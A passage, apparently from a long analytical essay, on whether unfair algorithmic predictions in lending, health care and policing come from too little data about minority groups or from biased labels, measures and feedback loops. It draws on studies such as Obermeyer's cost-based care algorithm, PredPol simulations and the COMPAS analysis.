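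Because rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on, Blattner and Nelson looked at whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on another loan, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years. This is a rough substitute for mortgage default, since only 42% of approved applicants who fell behind on another loan also fell behind on their mortgage.

Given one randomly chosen person who repaid and one who defaulted, the score ranked the person who repaid higher 86.3% of the time for non-minority applicants and 80.5% of the time for minority applicants. To find out why, the researchers trained their own models on data from 364,979 applicants, 22.9% of whom belonged to a minority. The table shows how often the most accurate type of model ranked such pairs correctly.

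| Training method | Non-minority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 88.7% | 84.0% |
| A separate model for each group | 88.7% | 83.9% |
| Separate models trained on equal numbers of people | 88.4% | 83.9% |
| One model, with both groups given equal weight | 88.6% | 84.0% |

None of the changes narrowed the gap much. In the third row, cutting the majority's examples to the minority's number lowered accuracy for the majority by only 0.3 points. This is strong evidence against the usual explanation, that the gap of nearly 5 points comes from having fewer examples of the minority.

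The contents of the credit files explained much more. The score ranked 72% of pairs correctly among people with one or two accounts and 85% among those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. Blattner and Nelson sorted files into nine types by thickness, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage. Differences in the mix of types accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap between minority and other applicants, and 53% of the gap between low-income and other applicants.

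Many minority applicants had thin files that also contained a serious past default, which makes it hard to tell who will default again. The researchers counted a file as thin if it had fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history. By that definition, about 43% of minority applicants had thin files, compared with 30% of others. Nearly all of that difference came from thin files with a serious default, which 24% of minority applicants had, compared with 11% of others.

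The rest of the gap was largest among people with no past default, for whom the score has to predict a first default. Adding records of payday loans, which the main bureaus often lack, did not narrow it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority incomes may be less stable, which would make a first default harder to predict from any credit file, but their evidence is indirect.

### What better information would change

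To estimate how noise affects lending, the researchers needed to know how often people just above the cutoff repay. American banks undergo regular examinations of their lending in poorer areas and lend more there shortly before each one, so the researchers compared the extra loans with the extra defaults. If a bank makes 10 extra loans and sees 3 extra defaults, borrowers at the margin default 30% of the time. The researchers estimated rates of 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. If lenders had held minority applicants to a higher standard, minority borrowers who barely qualified should have defaulted less often than others who barely qualified. The estimates don't show this, but they are too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

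Blattner and Nelson then built a model of lenders' decisions. In it, the errors in minority applicants' scores were typically 2.2 times as large as those in other applicants'. Making the scores equally precise raised the minority approval rate from 37.4% to 45.4%. The rate for other applicants was 54.5%, so this closed nearly half of the gap. The approval rate for low-income applicants rose much less, from 35.7% to 36.5%.

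These figures come from a simulation of equally precise scores, which nobody has yet produced. The simulation assumes that competing lenders reset their cutoff to break even once they make fewer bad loans. A lender with little competition might keep the savings instead.

More precise scores would still leave differences in repayment. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit files to census records and found that racial gaps in scores emerge by age 25, mainly because of missed payments in early adulthood. The paper's 2025 version tested the scores for bias and got conflicting results. Black borrowers fell behind more often than white borrowers with the same score, which suggests that the scores favour Black borrowers. But among borrowers who went on to repay, Black borrowers had received lower scores than white borrowers. Simulations by Blattner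 and Nelson show that noise can produce the first result without systematic error in the scores, provided the groups' underlying risks differ.

### The loans nobody made

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) explains that lenders train scoring models only on the applicants they accepted, because they never see how refused applicants would have repaid.

Suppose 1,000 people with thin files apply to a bank. It lends to the 100 with the best records, and 90 of them repay. Of the 900 it refuses, 540 would have repaid, but the bank has no repayment data on anyone it refused. If it assumes that all 900 would have defaulted, it adds 540 false labels to its training data. If it assumes that they resemble the people it accepted, it will expect 90% of them to repay when only 60% would.

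"Reject inference" methods estimate whether applicants whom a lender refused would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) explains that the difficulty depends on how the lender made its decisions. If it used only the features in its data, accepted applicants can offer some guidance about refused applicants with similar features. But if a loan officer also turned people away for reasons missing from the data, the accepted applicants would be safer than refused applicants with the same recorded features. The missing outcomes also distort tests of new models, because the lender can check predictions only for people whom the old system approved.

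A bank could get real labels for refused applicants by lending to a random sample of them. On the earlier terms, where a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 3, a loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying loses 0.6 units on average. Fifty such loans would cost the bank about 30 units, and about 20 borrowers would default and have worse credit files than before.

Without such loans, the shortage can sustain itself. Someone whom lenders refuse cannot build a repayment record, so their file is still thin when they next apply. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis". Hashimoto and colleagues modelled a similar process, in which dissatisfied users left rather than being turned away.

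### Better models and bank account data

A lender can also try to get more information from the files it has. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from machine learning. This could be because a flexible model can infer race from other features, or because it can find patterns in risk that a simple formula misses. The researchers concluded that the second reason explained most of the difference.

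More accurate predictions can leave some applicants worse off because they separate people whom the old model treated alike. Suppose a simple formula gives 100 applicants a 10% risk of default, and a better model gives half of them a 5% risk and the other half 15%. A lender that accepts risks up to 12% would approve all 100 using the formula but only 50 using the better model. If most of the 50 refused applicants belong to a minority group, that group receives fewer loans even though the predictions about its members have improved.

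New kinds of data might help people with little in their credit files. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, Zhao and Cochran (2025) tested cash-flow data, which records money entering and leaving bank accounts. They compared a traditional statistical model with a machine-learning model, each with and without this data. The table shows how often each model ranked a person who repaid above one who defaulted.

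| Model | Black and Hispanic people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, credit file only | 84.6% | 87.0% |
| Traditional, with bank account data | 84.8% | 87.4% |
| Machine learning, credit file only | 87.1% | 88.5% |
| Machine learning, with bank account data | 87.4% | 88.6% |

The accuracy gap fell from 2.4 to 1.2 points, but almost all of the improvement came from machine learning, and the bank account data added little. This result differs from the mortgage study, where the choice of model barely affected the gap. It does not contradict Fuster and colleagues, since higher accuracy for a group does not guarantee its members more loans.

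The study did not report results for the people who stand to gain most, because its data included only about 2,000 people without a conventional credit score and 3,000 who had a score but no more than two accounts. The researchers also tested the models on accounts that lenders had opened, which leaves out people whom every lender refused. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One funded the work.

### Language models and neighbourhoods

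Some lenders are beginning to use language models, which can process almost any information about an applicant. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small, publicly available models on 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied. Each model assessed every application twice, once with the applicant's actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same.

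In most comparisons, three of the four models denied applications significantly more often in the version with a minority neighbourhood. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama 3.1 denied 54.7% of applications when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 34.0% when it was mostly white. Mistral's decisions hardly differed between versions, but its stated reasons did. Among the New York applications it denied in both versions, it gave the reason "Other" for 51.3% when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 7.7% when it was white. An applicant can do little to correct or dispute such a vague reason.

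A model trained for finance cited applicants' credit history as a problem more often when they lived in certain minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history. This resembles the thin-file example, in which the lender relied on a group average because it knew little about the person. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the missing information may have exaggerated the effect.

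Instructing the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably reduce the gap. It cut Llama 3.1's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points but slightly widened Qwen's. The researchers did not use the models' standard prompt format, which may have weakened the instructions. The prompts also stated the neighbourhood's minority share, which a lender could leave out, though proxies for it might remain.

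### When lower accuracy means fewer loans

Premise 3 is that errors about a group lead to worse decisions for its members. For loans, whether this happens depends partly on whether the group's average reliability is above or below the cutoff. The next table shows the share of each group that the same invented lender approves with its cutoff of 670. It adds a second group, whose average reliability is 720.

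| Information about applicants | Average of 620 | Average of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 16% | 84% |
| Thick files | 13% | 87% |
| Thin files | 8% | 92% |

Noise pulls every estimate towards the group's average, so the first group gets fewer loans than it would without noise, and the second group gets more. This assumes the lender cares only about average risk. A lender that dislikes uncertainty might refuse more people with thin files in both groups.

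The extra loans may not benefit the people who get them. Someone in the second group whose true reliability is 650, and whose thin file shows 650, would be rated 685 and get a loan. With a thick file showing the same number, that person would be rated 664 and refused. If the borrower defaults, the default will damage their credit file and make later loans harder to get.

In one comparison by Zhao and Cochran using real data, a lender that relied only on a conventional credit score and accepted a default risk of up to 7% approved 81.5% of people. A more accurate model that added bank account data approved 79.4%, but the share of eventual defaulters who got credit fell from 31.6% to 27.1%. With a limit of 3%, the same change slightly raised approvals.

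Premise 3 is more convincing for US mortgages, where lenders approved only 37.4% of minority applicants, so the average minority applicant was probably below the cutoff. But harm can occur without changing the approval rate. When Blattner and Nelson removed everything but the credit score from their simulation, the minority approval rate stayed at 37.4%, but the rate of wrongful refusals rose from 9.7% to 14.0% and the rate of wrongful approvals fell from 14.1% to 9.8%.

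## Missing patients and misleading measures of need in health care

A medical AI system may serve Black patients badly because it was trained on data from too few of them, or because its training data, however plentiful, used a measure that understates how ill they are. Fixing the first problem takes data from more Black patients, while fixing the second takes a better measure. A hospital cannot tell which problem it has just by noticing that Black patients are going without care. Genetic risk scores are a clear example of missing patients, and an American programme for people with complex illnesses is the best-documented example of a misleading measure.

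### Genetic risk scores outside Europe

A polygenic risk score estimates how strongly a person's genes predispose them to a disease. *Polygenic risk scores in neurological disorders* describes two stages in building one. Researchers first compare the DNA of many people to estimate how much each common genetic variant raises the risk. They then add up these effects for a new person:

score = Σ βⱼ × xⱼ

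Here xⱼ is the number of copies of variant j that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and βⱼ is the variant's estimated effect. The second stage is just arithmetic, so the quality of the score depends on the βs, which come overwhelmingly from people of European ancestry. *A roadmap to increase diversity in genomic studies* (Fatumo et al., 2022) reports that about 86% of participants in 2021 were of European ancestry and about 1% were of African ancestry. The imbalance varies by trait. For studies of who starts smoking, *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* reports a European sample about 22 times as large as the African sample and 9 times as large as the East Asian sample.

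Most of the variants in a score are markers, which don't cause disease themselves but tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that does. How often the two occur together differs between populations. Suppose that in Europe 90% of people with a marker carry the harmful variant, compared with 5% of people without it. The marker then predicts 0.85 of the variant's full effect. If the figures in an African population are 50% and 30%, the marker predicts only 0.20 of the effect, but its weight in a score based on European data is still 0.85, more than four times what it should be. Variants also differ in frequency between populations, and some that matter in Africa may be too rare in Europe for a European study to detect.

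The loss of accuracy can be large. *Driving Global Health equity and precision medicine through African genomic data* cites a test of scores for 17 body measurements and blood results. The scores were built with data from European volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research collection, and their predictive power was 4.5 times lower in Africans than in Europeans. At that ratio, a score that accounted for 9% of the variation in a trait among Europeans would account for 2% among Africans.

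For heart disease, *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* cites a 2024 study by Topriceanu and colleagues that tested how often polygenic scores ranked a person with the disease above a person without it. They did so 77% of the time among white Europeans, 74% among South Asians and 66% among people of African ancestry, where guessing would score 50%. South Asians are about as scarce in genetic research as people of African ancestry, yet the scores lost little or no accuracy for them, so scarcity alone cannot explain the African result. *Explicitly modeling genetic ancestry to improve polygenic prediction accuracy for height* notes from research on US Latinos that accuracy depends on how closely a population's ancestry matches that of the people used to build the score. This fits Hardt's condition that a shortage of data does harm where the majority's pattern does not hold for the minority.

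There is also direct evidence that data from the missing group improve predictions. Genetic scores built from African participants predicted blood fats in other sub-Saharan Africans better than European scores did, even though they used fewer variants. Biased labels are unlikely to explain the difference, because laboratories measure blood fats the same way for everyone. *Integrative multi-omics and network biology in cardiovascular disease* reports that most participants in All of Us, the American research programme, come from communities that genetic research has neglected, so the programme may extend this finding to many diseases. However, Zink and colleagues found that participants who had trouble getting care have less complete records, which makes the programme's disease labels less reliable than a blood test.

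### Skin disease on dark skin

Photographs of skin disease have both faults. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) collected 656 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses from Stanford's clinics, with roughly equal numbers of patients with light and dark skin. They tested how well three existing systems could tell malignant lesions from benign ones, and all three did worse on dark skin. The best system ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 72% of the time on the lightest skin and 57% on the darkest. Another did no better than chance on the darkest skin.

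When the researchers retrained two of the systems on part of the new collection, the gap between light and dark skin closed. This supports premise 4, but the new images differed from the old ones in more than skin colour. They came from the same clinics as the test images, so similar cameras and a similar mix of diseases may have contributed to the improvement. Their labels were also confirmed by biopsy, whereas many skin collections rely on a dermatologist's opinion of the photograph. The dermatologists in the study were also less accurate on dark skin, so training on extra photographs labelled by opinion would have reproduced their mistakes in the system.

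*Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) describes other ways in which medical images can mislead. Dermatologists, for example, draw marks beside suspicious lesions, and a system can learn to rely on the ink. The paper also gives a reason not to expect too much from larger datasets alone. Among the 478 studies it compiled that used brain scans to diagnose Alzheimer's disease or its early signs, the larger ones tended to report lower accuracy. Large studies resemble ordinary practice more closely, so the accuracy reported in small ones was probably too high.

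### The cost of care in place of the need for it

For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to the inputs, target and scores of a commercial system in use, which researchers rarely get. American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so a prediction system helps to decide who gets one. By industry estimates, such systems cover about 200 million people a year.

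The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. The system used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to produce a score. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% for the programme. For other patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

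At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients were also more severely ill than white patients with the same scores, with higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and less well controlled diabetes. These differences appeared in measurements and laboratory tests, so the result does not rest only on doctors' diagnoses.

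This happened because of the label. Nobody had recorded "need for care", so the manufacturer trained the system to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. It predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The figures were also close at the highest scores, so an auditor who checked calibration against cost would have passed the system.

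Health care costs understate how sick Black patients are because they receive less care than equally ill white patients. Their care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but their costs were higher for emergency visits and dialysis, which often follow when earlier care has failed. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and doctors' prejudice. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were assigned a Black doctor.

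The cost figures were correct, unlike the bank's false labels in the earlier loan example. But they were a proxy for health need, and the gap between cost and need differed by race.

### Why more Black patients would not have helped

Suppose white patients with a given set of four conditions cost an average of $12,000 a year, and Black patients with the same conditions cost $10,200. A system trained on few Black patients might estimate the second figure at $9,000 or $11,500. If it were trained on a million, it would estimate $10,200 and rank the Black patient lower whenever it could distinguish the two. It could do this without data on race, because the kinds of care in a patient's claims can serve as proxies. Better data on Black patients would make the system's cost estimates more accurate, but would also make it underestimate how sick they are more consistently.

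Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own cost predictor on the hospital's patients. Of the patients it placed in the top 3%, 14.1% were Black, compared with 17.7% for the commercial system, which was trained on a national sample. The two figures come from slightly different sets of patients, so the drop may be partly due to chance, but training on local patients did not raise the Black share.

Changing the label, which is what a system is trained to predict, made a difference. The researchers trained three systems in the same way on the same patients and varied only the label. The table describes the patients each system placed in its top 3%.

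| Predicted outcome | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the Black share while changing the other columns by only a few points. However, a hospital that selects patients by illness captures less of its future spending. Since the programmes exist partly to save money, predicting cost made some sense. But none of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from a place, which is what the hospital wants to know.

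The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. It then kept the sample, features and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, although no Black patients had been added to the data. Few real systems are likely to provide a cleaner test of premise 4, and the premise fails in this case.

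The study's most quoted figure is its estimate that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two at the margin were equally ill. This procedure never brings in sick white patients from below the threshold, so the figure measures the size of the disparity rather than predicting whom a better system would choose. The 26.7% in the table is a more realistic guide to the Black share under such a system.

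Doctors could correct the scores but made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%. Human review of a biased score may therefore achieve little unless the reviewer has better information about need than the score contains.

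In the Commonwealth Fund's 2023 *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer still approved of using algorithms to find people who need preventive care, but said that many of the algorithms in use had the same bias.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

The two causes are harder to tell apart when a system reads images. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three large public collections of X-rays and counted how often each network labeled a patient with a recorded disease "no finding". If a hospital used such a network to decide whose scan a doctor reads first, the mislabeled patients would wait longest. The error was more common among women, younger people, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes,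 and more common still for some combinations, such as Hispanic women.

A shortage of examples does not explain this pattern well. Women supplied at least two fifths of the images in each collection. The groups with more missed disease also tended to have fewer false alarms, whereas a network that simply knew less about a group should make more mistakes of both kinds. (Larrazabal's experiment did show that a severe shortage of one sex lowers accuracy, but these collections were much closer to balance.)

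Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) offered a different explanation in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*. They pointed out that the groups differed in how often disease occurred in the data, and that the study applied one threshold to all of them. Suppose 60% of X-rayed patients in one group are ill and 30% in another, and a scan shows a faint shadow that is 1.5 times as common in ill people as in healthy ones. The probability of illness is then

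- first group: odds of 60/40 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69%
- second group: odds of 30/70 × 1.5 = 0.64, or 39%

If the network can infer the group from the image, as networks easily can for sex, and flags any scan with a probability of illness above 50%, it will flag this scan in the first group but not in the second. It will miss ill people with faint shadows more often in the second group, even though every probability is correct. A hospital could lower the threshold for that group or for everybody and accept more false alarms.

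The labels can also be wrong. The collections are too big for doctors to label by hand, so a program extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. Varoquaux and Cheplygina point out that the report on a follow-up scan may leave out what the doctor already knows, in which case the program records a visible disease as absent.

Labelling errors in the other direction, where healthy patients are labelled as ill, can create the appearance of underdiagnosis. Suppose a network misses 10% of ill patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. If the program has labelled 100 patients in one group as ill and all of them are, the measured miss rate is 10%. If 10 of the 100 labelled as ill in another group are healthy, the network misses 9 of the 90 ill patients and clears 9 of the 10 healthy ones. The measured miss rate is then 18%, although the network is equally accurate for both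 groups.

The gap could still be real despite these objections. Even if disease rates differ, one group still has more ill people who don't get a prompt diagnosis, and nobody has shown that label errors are common enough, or differ enough by race, to explain the gap. To settle the question, several radiologists would need to reread the same sample of scans from each group.

### When the instrument is wrong

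Pulse oximeters can introduce errors before any record exists. The device clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. How much of each the blood absorbs depends on how much oxygen it carries, and the device converts the ratio of the two absorptions into a percentage using a scale its maker worked out on volunteers. Dark skin also absorbs some of the light, which can make the reading too high.

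*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial blood tests, which measure oxygen directly. Among patients at a Michigan hospital whose oximeter showed a reassuring 92 to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients' measurements and 3.6% of the white patients'. A system that uses the oximeter reading to predict who is deteriorating will treat patients whose oxygen is overestimated as safer than they are.

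The benefit of adding more Black patients to the training data depends on what the system is learning to predict. If the label is the blood test, the system can learn from a larger sample that an oximeter reading of 94% corresponds to a different blood oxygen level in some patients, provided it has a feature related to skin colour. If the label is an oximeter reading, such as "oxygen fell below 90%", the same error affects both the prediction and the label it is checked against, so the system would look accurate however many patients the developer added.

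Underrepresentation may still play a part earlier, when pulse oximeters are tested. Under guidance from 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted tests on as few as ten healthy volunteers, of whom only two had to have dark skin. In January 2025 it proposed at least 150 participants across a range of skin tones. If a manufacturer tests too few people with dark skin, the device's measurement errors can end up in the data of every hospital that buys it, however diverse the hospital's patients are.

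### Language models that know the patient's race

Hospitals also increasingly use language models, which raise a problem that neither missing patients nor misleading measures describe well. Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only the description of the patient. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the patient was described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes.

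A later experiment tested teams of models that discuss a case before reaching a decision. Wang, Wang and Yang built 20 such teams from five openly available models and four ways of organizing the discussion. According to SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026), they took 120 real emergency visits to a Boston hospital and made copies that differed only in the word for the patient's race. The teams judged the version with a Black patient more urgent in 57 of 60 runs, and there was no difference in the other three. The teams could do this while their members passed the usual checks on accuracy and group averages.

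The consistency is striking, but it does not show how large the shift was. The runs also used the same cases and five models, so they are not 60 independent pieces of evidence. It is also unclear whether the shift harms Black patients. Being seen sooner would help patients whose illness others tend to underestimate, but in a crowded emergency department it would also make someone else wait longer. To tell whether the models are correcting a bias or adding one, researchers would need to know how urgent each case really was.

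The medical facts were identical in every copy, so the shift must come from what the models associate with a word. Adding more patients' records would change the shift only if it altered that association, and the direction of the change would depend on how doctors had treated those patients.

*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) warns that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect inequity, while the federal government narrows its requirements. Most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients, so much less is known about other groups.

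### Telling the two causes apart

A hospital can run four comparisons to distinguish the effects of missing patients from those of a misleading measure if it has a second, more trustworthy measure of the outcome for a sample of each group. This second measure might be a biopsy, a blood test or a fresh reading by several specialists.

| Comparison | If patients are missing | If the measure is misleading |
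|---|---|---|
| How well the system predicts its own label | Worse for the group | Possibly as good for every group |
| The label against the trusted measure, for equally ill people | The same in every group | Consistently lower or higher for one group |
| Retraining with half of the group's examples | More errors about the group on the trusted measure | Little change in the gap on the trusted measure |
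| Retraining on the same people with a better label | Little change | A smaller gap |

The second comparison is the most useful, and it requires no training. The system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied failed it by $1,801 a year. Genetic scores for blood fats should pass it but fail the first and third. If a system fails all of the comparisons, the experiments with deliberately falsified labels suggest that correcting the label should come first.

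The trusted measure has to come from a fair sample. Doctors order arterial blood tests mainly for patients they are already worried about, so existing results may not represent everyone who wears an oximeter. The sample also needs to be reasonably large. If a system misses 20% of ill patients in one group and 10% in another, testing 200 ill patients from each group would estimate the difference only to within about 7 percentage points. A single hospital may not have 200 ill patients from a small minority, and would then have to pool its results with those of other hospitals that use the same system.

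## Crime prediction and groups recorded too often

Police data often overrepresent some minorities relative to their share of offending, because officers, like the inspectors in the factory example, find more offences where they look more. This is the opposite of the data shortage that the argument from underrepresentation starts with.

The data lack the offenders the police never looked for, which could also be called a shortage. But those missing offenders come mostly from groups the police watch less, and the people harmed are in the data. Premise 1 is therefore false for the harmed group.

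### Drug arrests in Oakland

To measure over-recording, researchers need crime data that does not depend on patrols. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used a national health survey to estimate how many people took illegal drugs in each part of Oakland, California. The estimated rate was fairly even across the city, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as other areas.

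Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police forces. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. It borrows from earthquake research the idea that each event makes others nearby more likely for a while:

predicted rate = background rate + Σ θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since crime i)

Here θ sets how strongly one crime raises the forecast, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. If ω is 0.1, the effect halves about every week. "Crime" means recorded crime, so the model forecasts where the police will next record a crime.

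If the police had followed these forecasts in 2011, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about equally common in all three groups. In a second test, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm then predicted a growing gap in crime between the targeted places and the rest of the city.

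One objection is that people do not always take drugs where they live. HRDAG, the human rights research group where Lum worked, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. Street dealing might still explain part of the difference in arrests. The second test does not depend on where people use drugs, though it does depend on the assumed 20%.

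In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol said that it did not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. PredPol thus conceded that drug records can reflect selective enforcement, but its answer leaves open how far the same problem affects records of burglary or car theft.

### Two districts with equal crime

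Whether an initial imbalance grows depends on how the police use crime records to assign patrols. Two hypothetical districts, East and West, have the same amount of crime, and every patrol in either district records one crime. Last year the police recorded 60 crimes in East and 40 in West, only because they patrolled East more. They have 100 patrols a year and allocate them using the previous year's records.

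| | Patrols in proportion to records | Patrols in proportion to the square of records |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 East, 40 West | 69 East, 31 West |
| Year 2 | 60 East, 40 West | 84 East, 16 West |
| Year 3 | 60 East, 40 West | 96 East, 4 West |
| Year 4 | 60 East, 40 West | 100 East, 0 West |

The second rule represents any policy that concentrates patrols on the places that look worst, as hot-spot policing does. It turns a modest error into total neglect of West within four years. The proportional rule neither enlarges nor corrects the error. Under both rules, each year's records appear to confirm the previous year's decision.

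Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used an urn model to prove what happens under the proportional rule when chance plays a part. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for one district and black for the other. Each day the police draw a ball, visit the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

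When crime is equal, the true figure is 50%, but the police never learn this because the share of red balls settles at a random level. The likely range of that level depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With 60 red and 40 black, the share typically ends up within about 5 percentage points of 60%, but with 3 red and 2 black, it can easily end up 20 points away.

Even a small real difference in crime has a drastic effect in the long run. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second should get 52% of the patrols. It eventually gets all of them. The reason is that

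new records from a district ∝ its share of existing records × its crime rate

The existing records already reflect the difference in crime rates, so every round counts that difference again. But the second district's share of patrols can grow very slowly. If each district starts with 50 records, the formula implies that the second district would still have only about 71% of the patrols after the police had recorded 1.4 million crimes.

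Patrols converge on one area faster when crime rates differ more between areas and when old records are discarded sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most drug incidents, giving each old record a 1% chance of being deleted each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on the area with more estimated drug crime, although it had only 57% of the two areas' total.

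Their remedy is to discard more records from places the police visit more often. Suppose officers spend 90% of their time in one district and 10% in another, and bring back 90 records from the first and 10 from the second. Discarding 90% of the first set and 10% of the second leaves 9 from each, which correctly suggests equal crime. This correction uses less data on the group, rather than the additional data called for in Premise 4. It assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime, and equally inclined to record it, in both districts.

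### When victims supply the records

Police discover only a small part of recorded crime themselves. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and officers on the scene about 6%. A burglary victim can call the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby, so Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) argue in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* that research on feedback loops has limited implications for systems trained on victims' reports.

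The urn model largely supports them. Suppose one district has twice as much crime as the other, and residents' reports count as much as officers' discoveries. Ensign and colleagues' formula then gives the first district 73% of the patrols instead of the correct 67%. With discoveries alone, it would get 100%. But in their simulations of PredPol's own algorithm, runaway feedback remained a problem even with many reports from residents.

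The formula also assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally often. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using survey data on how often victims in each district went to the police. The predicted hot spots moved from districts with high crime and low reporting to districts where people reported more. If a district has 200 robberies and its residents report 20% of them, the police receive 40 reports. A district with 100 robberies and a reporting rate of 60% produces 60 reports, so it appears to have more robberies. The first district is underrepresented in the data, and its residents get too little protection. A minority whose members distrust the police can therefore be recorded too often as suspects and too rarely as victims.

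Evidence from real deployments is limited. According to The Markup (2021), PredPol's founders found about the same rate of arrests for people of colour in Los Angeles whether their software or human analysts chose the hot spots. The trial randomly assigned each day to one method, which makes the comparison fair. But both methods could be equally biased, and the trial did not test the effects of long-term use.

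In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime in seven of the eight, and in five it produced the smallest gap in patrols between Black and white neighbourhoods. Simple hot-spot maps also had feedback loops, but PredPol's bias generally grew faster, so it might do worse over several years. In some runs the excess patrols went to white neighbourhoods.

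That last result is a reason not to assume that feedback always harms the same group, because the loop enlarges whatever imbalance it starts with. However, the simulation treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as the true ones and applied one reporting rate everywhere, so it could not detect any bias already in the records.

### COMPAS in Broward County

Police and courts also make predictions about individuals. In 2013 a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man in Chicago with no violent record, to warn him against committing crimes. McDaniel was on a list, based partly on arrest data, of about 400 people whom the police expected to be involved in violence.

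The best-known system of this kind is COMPAS, sold by the company Northpointe. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, officials used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical account of the news organization's 2016 investigation, compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with arrests over the following two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

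| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

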